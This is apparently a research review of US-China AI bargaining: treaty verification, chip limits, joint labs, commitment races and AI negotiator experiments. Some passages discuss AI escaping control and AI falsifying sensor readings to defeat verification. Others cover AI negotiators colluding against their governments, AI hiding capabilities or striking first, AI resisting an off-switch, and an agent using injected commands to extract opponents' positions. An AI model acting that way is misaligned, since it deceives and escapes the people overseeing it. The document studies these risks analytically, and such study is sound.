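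Suppose the whole stake is worth 1 and cooperation gives each side half. A secret breach that succeeds wins the whole stake, while one that fails leaves the cheater with 0.2 after retaliation. Cheating then has a higher expected value than cooperating if its chance of success is above 37.5%. A risk-averse government would want better odds, but one that expected its rival to cheat might accept worse ones.

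These odds depend on how well each side can see what the other is doing. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on satellites and inspections to monitor missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Forethought worries that a country could secretly develop the technology it needed to break away. Inspecting only known data centres would not solve this, since the race could continue in hidden ones.

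If both countries left their AI projects open to sabotage, as under MAIM, a country that cheated would need a much larger lead to be safe. Delaney describes a version in which the two countries slowly raise their capabilities together under a continuing threat of sabotage. Punishing small violations would then be fairly safe, but a country that discovered a large violation late might have to choose between a major attack and defeat.

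Forethought also suggests that each side could hand the decision to retaliate to AI systems, so that its rival could not hope it would back down at the last minute. If the systems responded proportionately, this would be less crude than the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons if an attack killed the country's leaders. But each side would have to verify what the other's system would do. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments could help with coercion as well as cooperation, because a state could bind itself to a threat as firmly as to a promise.

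#### A joint enforcer

The United States and China could also build an impartial, AI-controlled military strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have won everything. Forethought thinks AI could change this if the two countries designed the controlling systems together, checked the systems' goals and made them tamper-proof.

A single undetected breach could be more dangerous here than in any other arrangement. If one country hid a flaw in the enforcer's software and used it to take control, that country would gain an army its rival had helped pay for. The enforcer could also escape everyone's control, and by design neither country would be strong enough to defeat it. The technology would therefore have to be extremely reliable before building an enforcer made sense.

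#### Merged functions

Merging would be a less dramatic option. The members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly so that mutual dependence would make war unthinkable. A secret breach of a shared trade policy would not give anyone a decisive advantage.

Shared institutions would not prevent a secret AI project. Merging institutions is also slow. The euro was introduced in 1999, 47 years after the European Coal and Steel Community began work. The American policy of de-risking also aims for less integration, not more.

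#### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China merge their development of the most advanced AI. They argue that an agreement to stop development would be much harder to reach than nuclear disarmament. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools or hospitals, while giving up advanced AI also means losing new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth.

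Unlike missiles, AI models cost almost nothing to copy, so a leader could let its rival catch up immediately by sharing its best one. But a promise to share is hard to believe, because the leader could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret. If both countries worked in the world's best laboratory, each would know what the best model could do.

The laboratory would combine the staff and knowledge of a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, and it would adapt each model into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run the models. Otherwise, one country could run thousands of times as many copies of the same model and dominate the other.

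A secret competitor would have to outperform the laboratory while hiding its staff and chips from people who knew the field well. That makes cheating harder than under a simple promise to share. But each country would already have the best existing model, so a secret project could start from it. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough, and a hidden supply of chips could provide that lead.

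The equal split would also be hard to negotiate. A country with a clear lead would probably demand more than half, and the United States is restricting sales of the chips it would have to share. A joint laboratory seems more realistic if it begins with safety research, where a breach would not give anyone a decisive advantage, but it would then protect much less against a secret project.

Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to be safer because neither country would have to cut corners to stay ahead. However, both versions of its model would share the same base, so a flaw that testing missed could affect both countries at once.

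### When partial reassurance is enough

No promise discussed here would fully reassure a country that was certain the United States would win and abuse its victory. Patell and Guest argue that real governments are likely to be less sure. These governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Restraint then only has to reduce their fear enough that they don't attack.

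In the earlier example, China attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall chance of domination is 32%, so China attacks. If American promises reduced the last probability from 50% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 19% and China would hold back, though it would still think an American victory carried a serious risk.

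Reassurance also works better if an attack is less likely to succeed. If China had just a 50% chance of stopping the American project, it would attack only if the chance of domination was above 40%. This supports Mazarr's combination of promises and resilience, although the promises would have to come first, because hardening data centres before making them could provoke an attack.

A promise may not have to last forever. If China expected to catch up within five years, it would need protection only until then. A deposit of chips kept abroad for those five years could be enough, even if nobody believed it would restrain the United States indefinitely.

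Restraint measures could backfire by suggesting to China that the United States knew it was about to win. If China initially saw a 25% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would abuse that advantage once it had it, the overall chance of abuse would be 12.5%. A dramatic promise that lowered the chance of abuse given an advantage to 30%, but raised the chance of an advantage to 50%, would increase the overall chance to 15%. Patell and Guest think the benefits of restraint probably outweigh this risk for measures such as new rules on secret weapons, which would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was coming.

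Rivals might also use the ability to make binding promises to demand further concessions. Patell and Guest therefore want research on commitments limited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Even a limited promise could affect how carefully China develops AI. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Chinese leaders would have more room for precautions if they believed the United States did not intend to use AI against their rule, and that a threat to the Communist Party's survival could push them to cut corners on safety.

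## Hidden capabilities and the checking of agreements

Penalties do not deter a state that expects to cheat undetected. Secrecy can also keep rivals from reaching an agreement at all, because of the private information problem that Fearon identified.

### How secrecy defeats a deal

Suppose A leads in AI and makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how strong B is. A weak B would win a conflict with probability 0.2 and a strong B with probability 0.5, and conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak B therefore accepts any offer above 0.1, while a strong B accepts only offers above 0.4.

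A could offer a little over 0.4, which B would accept whether it is weak or strong, and keep almost 0.6. Or A could offer a little over 0.1. A weak B would accept, leaving A with almost 0.9, but a strong B would refuse, and A would get 0.4 from the conflict. The low offer is better for A if A thinks the chance that B is weak is above 40%. At 70%, A expects 0.75 from the low offer and knowingly accepts a 30% chance of conflict.

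A strong B could avoid the conflict by proving its strength, but just claiming to be strong is not enough, since a weak B would claim the same. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If B has found a flaw in the software that runs A's data centres, A will fix the flaw as soon as B demonstrates it. A leader may instead be tempted to understate its progress, so that its rival doesn't attack before the work is finished.

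*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites similar findings about ordinary arms races. In one model, states that others consider weak tend to arm secretly to get better terms. In another, states prefer to hide their capabilities even when this makes war more likely.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in a race take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In their model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but a state that leads by *D* wins with probability

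1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mD*)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if *m* = 1, 82% if *m* = 5 and almost always if *m* = 20.

Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to change who wins. If two states learn that they are far apart, they compete less and can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, and the race is safer if both capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. When a small lead is decisive, public knowledge of both capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

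In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary version of the model, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) put the switch at about *m* = 6 for one set of assumptions. At that value, the side with a lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. They expected a race to be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers were still unsure which methods would work. Publishing each side's progress is therefore riskier when both use the same methods and are only months apart.

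Not knowing how far a rival has progressed can also be dangerous. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to delay. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government continued partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

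Risk also rises in the model if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each state then relies partly on the other's caution and has less reason to be cautious itself. The loser's safety seems likely to matter for AI, since the loser's system could also escape control.

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that bargaining over shares describes such a race well, because the winner may gain so much so suddenly. But the states in their model cannot make agreements. If an agreement limited what both states could build, and each could check that the other was complying, learning that the rival was close would be less dangerous.

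### Declared systems and secret projects

Any verified slowdown, including the one in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, requires each side to check that its rival's declared systems comply with the terms and that the rival has no secret project.

Declared systems are easier to check than secret ones because inspectors know where they are and can install instruments there. To rule out a secret project, inspectors would have to search a whole country, and they might still miss one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a secret project, and a search would find such a project 80% of the time. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 8%, which may still be too high if one hidden project could win everything.

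Even declared systems can be hard to monitor. It is easier for inspectors to tell whether a data centre is training a new model than what an existing model is working on. In 2025 this mattered less, because existing models did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI's contribution has since grown. An agreement signed now might therefore have to cover what models do after training, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

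### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full treaty text. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

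The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body would run the monitoring. Other countries would have to join or face restrictions, because a pause by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

#### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs, and computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia AI chip.

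| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared and monitored site |

These limits are first guesses, and the technical body could change them. The main limit is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep producing more capable models from the same amount of training.

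The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the chip limit by accident.

Developers who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to submit their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began.

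#### Moving chips to monitored sites

Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and place them in declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they were, while many smaller clusters would have to move. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

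Authorities would start with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues expect them to find those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest could take two years, so some countries would probably miss the 120-day deadline without intending to cheat.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because the supply chain depends on few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

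#### Restricting research

Limits on chips would lose their effect if algorithms kept improving at their historical rate of about threefold a year, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would continue.

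The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach, and their work would be very hard to detect.

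Tracking scientists would also give governments a power they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think an unrestricted race would concentrate power far more.

#### Inspections and responses to violations

A country that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. If the executive council agreed, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

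Because the council acts by consensus and would initially have only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it would not show what was at the site.

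A country accused of a violation would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could carry such messages but not verify the answers. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the project, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

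This resembles MAIM, but with numerical red lines and a procedure before anyone attacks. Since the council could not punish either of its two founding members without that member's consent, each would still be deterred mainly by the other's threat of sabotage. A nuclear power might also break its promise not to retaliate once a rival had bombed one of its data centres.

An open violation would threaten the treaty even more. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, but it might refuse. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but they left these out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

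### What the methods can detect

Most methods work well for large data centres and badly for small ones. The table gives the assessment of Scher and colleagues in November 2025:

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | Who bought chips and whether any are missing | Usable, but smuggled chips leave gaps |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Usable |
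| Physical inspection | Chips at a suspected site | Usable, but less reliable for clusters near the 16-chip limit |
| Cameras, power sensors and network limits | Whether declared chips are training a model | Possible with inspectors on site; research is at an early stage |
| Location tracking through chip software | Chips whose owners install the update | A supplement that a determined state could defeat |
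| Secure mechanisms in the chips | What chips are doing, without a permanent inspector | Two to five years of development for strong versions |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and prohibited research | Usable, but dependent on people coming forward |

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and the power lines are visible from space. A country could hide such a site inside an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of electricity, but inspectors could visit every smelter. Smuggling is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

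Inspectors can use network speed to tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. Chips connected by slow cables would therefore be useful for running models but not for training them. Better methods of training across scattered sites would undermine this check, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

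*Hardware-enabled guarantees* would build such checks into the chips. A protected part of the chip could record how much training it had done and sign the record so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. The chip could also stop working unless several countries regularly gave permission. Weaker versions might be ready in months, but a version that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues took this range from a 2024 report and kept it in late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since. Manufacturers would then need perhaps four more years to replace existing chips, though Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting them could take one or two.

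AI could make all of these methods less reliable. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that it may be very difficult to build verification that resists highly capable AI adversaries. A system that can hack a company like Hugging Face might also be able to falsify a sensor's readings. Checks that depend on software are most exposed to this. Having both a camera and a human inspector at the same site would at least force a cheater to deceive both.

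### When cheating pays

A secret project can use many chips and finish quickly, or use few and attract less attention. Suppose it needs 10²⁷ FLOP to gain a decisive advantage. If its monthly chance of detection is *h* and it takes *T* months, the chance that it stays hidden until it finishes is (1 − *h*)^*T*. In the earlier example of two countries growing at the same rate, cheating was worthwhile if its chance of success exceeded 37.5%.

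The times below follow from the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues use. The 10²⁷ FLOP and the detection rates are assumptions. The last column shows what happens if algorithms improve for one more year before the project starts, so that it needs only a third as much computing power:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Monthly chance of detection | Months needed | Chance of staying hidden | Same chance after a year of better algorithms |
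|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 384 | 2% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 38 | 14% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 3.8 | 25% | 63% |

At first, cheating isn't worthwhile for a project of any size. After a year of better algorithms, it is worthwhile for the two larger projects, even though the inspectors are no worse at their job. Restrictions on research can therefore matter as much as better inspections.

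Detection also has to come early enough for someone to stop the project. If the other side needs two months to confirm a violation and respond, the project with 100,000 chips has to stay hidden for only its first 1.8 months, which raises its chance of success from 25% to 52%, even without better algorithms. The draft's short deadlines help, but sanctions would probably take too long to stop a project of this size.

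Frequent alarms are dangerous if many of them are false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and that suspicious evidence turns up 80% of the time when it is cheating and 10% of the time when it isn't. Once such evidence turns up, the chance that the rival is cheating is still only about 30%. An attack based on that evidence would hit an innocent country about 70% of the time, whereas an inspection could show whether the rival is cheating.

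### Inspection against secrecy

The information that proves compliance can also help a rival. An inspector who examines a training run may learn how to build a better model, and a register of data centres can be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this vulnerability partly as an advantage, because a country is less likely to break out of the agreement if others can quickly disable its chips. A country that fears an unprovoked attack will see it as a threat. Inspections also prevent a weak country from bluffing about its strength, so it may demand something in return for opening its sites.

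Cold War treaties dealt with this by limiting what inspectors could see. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could wait outside a former missile factory and weigh or sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left, but they could not go in. That worked because a missile is large and has to leave through the gate. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because a model can be sent over a network and a data centre's power use gives only a rough idea of what its chips are doing.

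The draft bans inspectors from removing data or storage devices from training sites. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection have to approve the inspection team. Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but it also gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to do so. Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about such sites, so the draft offers them and their families asylum.

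These protections seem hard to reconcile with another provision, which would require the technical body to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Both countries could then reach their own conclusions, which Scher and colleagues think they would insist on doing. But an American company would have to assume that anything it gave the technical body would reach Beijing, and a third country would be exposing its data centres to two foreign intelligence services.

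Hardware-enabled guarantees could ease the conflict, since a chip could report that it had stayed below 10²² FLOP without revealing the model or the data. Each side would still have to trust the chip. Chinese officials might suspect that a chip designed in the United States contained a hidden way to spy on them or switch the chip off, and American officials could have the same worry about a Chinese one. Both countries would need to examine the design and to test chips picked at random from the production line, which would reveal some of the chipmakers' most valuable secrets.

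## AI systems that bargain for their owners or for themselves

So far, people have made the offers and decided which to accept. AI systems could take over some or all of this work. A government might use a system for advice, let it negotiate deals that officials must then approve, or authorize it to make deals and carry out threats.

Software can exchange hundreds of offers in the time diplomats need for one, which would help if the balance of power were changing from month to month. It can also negotiate many issues at once. Suppose country A places 70% of a deal's value on chip exports and 30% on inspections, while country B does the reverse. Splitting both issues evenly gives each side half of what it wants, but letting A have its way on chips and B on inspections gives each side 70%. With dozens of issues, a system could find trades that human negotiators would miss, though the officials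 who approved the deal might not understand it.

Giving a system authority to act also changes how believable its threats are. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. For the same reason, a government would struggle to withdraw an automated threat it had made by mistake.

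### The race to commit first

A future winner's promises are hard to believe because the winner could break them. AI might create the opposite problem by making it so easy for systems to commit that they do it too soon. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Unless they have a reputation to protect, such agents threaten others who might give in, and give in to threats they believe, so whoever commits first gets more. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

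Suppose two parties are dividing a stake. Each can commit to taking 60%, or stay flexible and accept whatever a committed rival leaves:

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 50%, B 50% | A 40%, B 60% |
| A commits to 60% | A 60%, B 40% | Both get nothing |

If the demand is 60% of the stake, A does better by committing when it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that B has committed. If the demand is 90%, the limit rises to 80%, because a flexible party would get only 10% from a committed rival and so has little to lose from a clash. Both parties are more careful when a clash would be more destructive. If each side would lose as much as the whole stake is worth, the limit for a 60% demand falls to about 7%. But a party that is confident its rival has not committed will still commit.

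The outcome depends on when each party learns of the other's commitment. If B finds out before committing, it settles for 40%, but if neither finds out, both may commit and get nothing. Both would gain from learning more about each other first, yet each has a reason to commit before thinking it through.

Threats of this kind are fairly rare among people and might be rare among AI systems too, but Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a commitment permanent by changing its own code, and could prove more easily than a person that it had done so. Powerful systems may also be harder to punish and care less about their reputations. Easier proof could also help, because a rival can adapt to a commitment it has verified. The danger is greatest if systems can commit quickly but need much longer to prove that they have done so. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem,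 but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

### Why capable systems could still fail to agree

Two systems can clash even if each asks only for what it considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, both punish anyone who demands too much, but one defines a fair share by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the greatest satisfaction it could hope for. Suppose A's satisfaction is proportional to its share, B's is proportional to the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fight. A would get 66.7% under Nash's rule, and B would get 38.2% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If each insists on the rule that favours it, they fight because their claims exceed the stake by just under 5%.

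In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that neither alignment nor intelligence would rule out such failures. Aligned systems could still come into conflict when their developers want to avoid it, just as American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war in 1962 although both wanted to avoid one. Greater intelligence does not help systems agree if several rules are reasonable and each favours a different side. Systems may also start with different assumptions about each other, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

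A system that accepted every offer would avoid conflict, but others would exploit it. The systems could instead negotiate over which rule to use, but the choice of rule also favours one side, so they would face the same problem. Torges thinks that sufficiently reasonable systems might settle on a rule by discussing it, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

The danger is greater if companies develop their systems separately, because systems trained together can learn to reach agreements with each other. Torges compares this with human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Average offers usually fall between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

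*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament of negotiating software in which training conditions strongly affected performance. An agent trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. Training it against rivals solved that problem, but it then failed because its inputs in use differed from those in training. The agents were competing for business and did not disagree about fairness, but the result is a reason to test negotiators from different developers together before relying on them.

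### Delayed and conditional commitments

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which covers two AI agents called Alice and Bob, shows where a remedy could take effect. Their bargaining has three steps:

1. Before a time *T*, each agent can make commitments, find out about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Commitments can be partial, such as never accepting less than 50%.
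2. At *T*, each agent knows the complete bargaining procedure to which the other has committed.
3. After *T*, the procedures produce demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the stake. If not, each does what it said it would do without a deal, which could mean fighting.

Unlike in Fearon's explanations for war, the players in this model have no private information and can fully believe every commitment. Alice and Bob can still end up in conflict if they choose incompatible procedures before *T*.

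They could reduce this risk by making only partial commitments early and deciding the rest after learning more. But if Alice waits, Bob may commit to a high demand. She could refuse any information about his commitments until she has made her own, so that he gains nothing by committing early. If Bob does the same, each will commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

Commitments can also depend on what the other agent does. For example, Alice could adopt a procedure that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's procedure would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Two agents with this procedure could split the stake equally, but either would fight a rival that had committed to demanding 60%.

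A renegotiation clause addresses this case. It takes effect only if the demands clash and both procedures contain it. In the 60% game, it might give each side 30% instead of nothing. Both sides are clearly better off with the clause once a clash has happened, but it also makes committing less risky. A would now commit if it thought the chance that B had committed was below 50%, compared with 20% without the clause. The clause therefore helps reliably only if having it doesn't make the parties more demanding.

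### Agreements among developers

Torges suggests that developers could settle these questions before their systems start bargaining. They could agree on a shared rule for fair division, similar training environments or common instructions for high-stakes negotiations. Developers are better placed to agree now than their systems will be later, because developers know less about which rule would favour them. This is another version of the argument for signing early, while the parties are behind a partial veil of ignorance.

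Torges expects such an agreement to be largely self-enforcing, since incompatible systems would harm both developers. That depends on how the systems respond when someone breaks the agreement. If one developer's system asks for 50% but accepts 40% whenever the other side insists on 60%, its rival can gain by secretly building a more demanding system. The shared rule therefore has to include refusing unfair demands, which brings back some risk of conflict.

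Developers could also build one system together, for example through a joint laboratory. This would remove bargaining between separate systems, but the owners would still have to agree on what their system should do. Torges thinks separate but compatible systems would probably be easier to arrange, because two organisations would not have to merge.

If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its rules, but in a close race each may lock in its own rules before seeing anyone else's. Testing every new system against existing ones would encourage later developers to adapt, but it would also reward whoever released a system first, which could make developers race harder.

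### Experiments with AI negotiators

In the largest of the recent experiments, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less total value for the two sides.

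The agent that claimed the most value sent messages containing commands that made its opponents reveal their positions. Its opponents' ratings of the experience were in the bottom 4%. The overall winner prepared at length, protected its plans from such attacks and reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

Extracting an opponent's bargaining position could matter a great deal between states. A government that learned the worst terms its rival's system would accept could hold out for terms close to those. Each side would therefore have to guard its system's instructions as carefully as its military secrets.

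Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people with a stronger model get better terms. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and let AI agents trade the employees' belongings without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, with the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a large difference when the median price was $12. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

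The people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus scored 4.05 and deals made by Haiku scored 4.06. If this carries over to diplomacy, a lead in AI would both raise a state's chance of winning a conflict and get it better terms within the bargaining range. But these were small trades among colleagues, and a government would examine a treaty much more closely.

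Payne's experiment is closer to a dispute between states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, they announced an intention and separately chose an action, so they could bluff. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

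Deadlines greatly changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, where it was much more willing to escalate. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one. A technical fault could cause similar unintended escalation by a system with authority to carry out threats.

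These results apply more to crises than to treaty talks. The states were fictional, every game had a winner, and the players were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, rapid AI progress could create real deadlines, and a negotiator that was restrained in ordinary tests might act differently under them. None of these experiments tested whether a party would keep a deal after becoming strong enough to break it, which is the main difficulty with deals between states.

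### When AI has aims of its own

An AI negotiator might also bargain for itself. If two governments relied on such systems, the systems could agree on terms that favored themselves over the governments, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*. People and AI systems could also bargain openly and peacefully, with people offering compensation for an AI's work or for its promise not to sabotage safety research.

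In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to the case where bargaining between AI systems and humans fails. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with human ones and are roughly as powerful as people. Similar power matters because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. The systems could fight as one side in a civil war, so they would not need a government of their own.

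In Goldstein's version, war destroys part of the stake and the winner takes the rest. Suppose war would destroy 20%, and AI puts its chance of winning at 60% while people put it at 30%. AI then wants at least 48% of the stake and people want at least 56%. These add up to 104%, so no deal is possible. People who thought AI could never win would expect to get 80% by fighting, so they would offer AI at most 20%. AI would prefer to fight if it put its chance of winning above 25%.

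Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Benchmark scores are hard to convert into a chance of winning a war, and there have been no wars between people and AI to learn from. AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly in new situations. They may also analyse the same evidence differently from people, and both sides would have reasons to bluff.

The commitment problem could also be worse because AI keeps improving. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning now but will have only a 30% chance against the next generation of systems. In the two-period model, a fall that large makes it better for people to attack now than to wait. The AI could expect this and strike first, or hide what it can do. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave no time to adjust a deal gradually.

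The most obvious compromises between people and AI would also shift power from one to the other. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let an AI improve itself. States that bargain over computing power face the same problem.

If a war began, it could be unusually hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or civilians because each has something similar to lose. AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side's payoff is 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. That confidence may be hard to reach without familiar limits to rely on.

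Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making AI systems more like people. He also suggests giving AI property rights, a role in democratic politics or even its own territory. Trade would give AI something to lose from war, but property and territory would also give it resources to fight with. Limiting growth addresses the power shift more directly, but rival countries would first have to agree on the limit.

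## What the United States, China and other states have negotiated

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks, warn each other about serious AI incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not said what counts as an incident or which decisions need a human, and they had never agreed to limit how fast AI improves.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

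Official talks began in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), they stalled because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) suggests the delegations were less mismatched than that, since the Chinese one also included the ministries of science and industry, and the American one included the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

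In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), each side already favoured this policy and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

Talks resumed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19, before the White House had formally announced it, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted.

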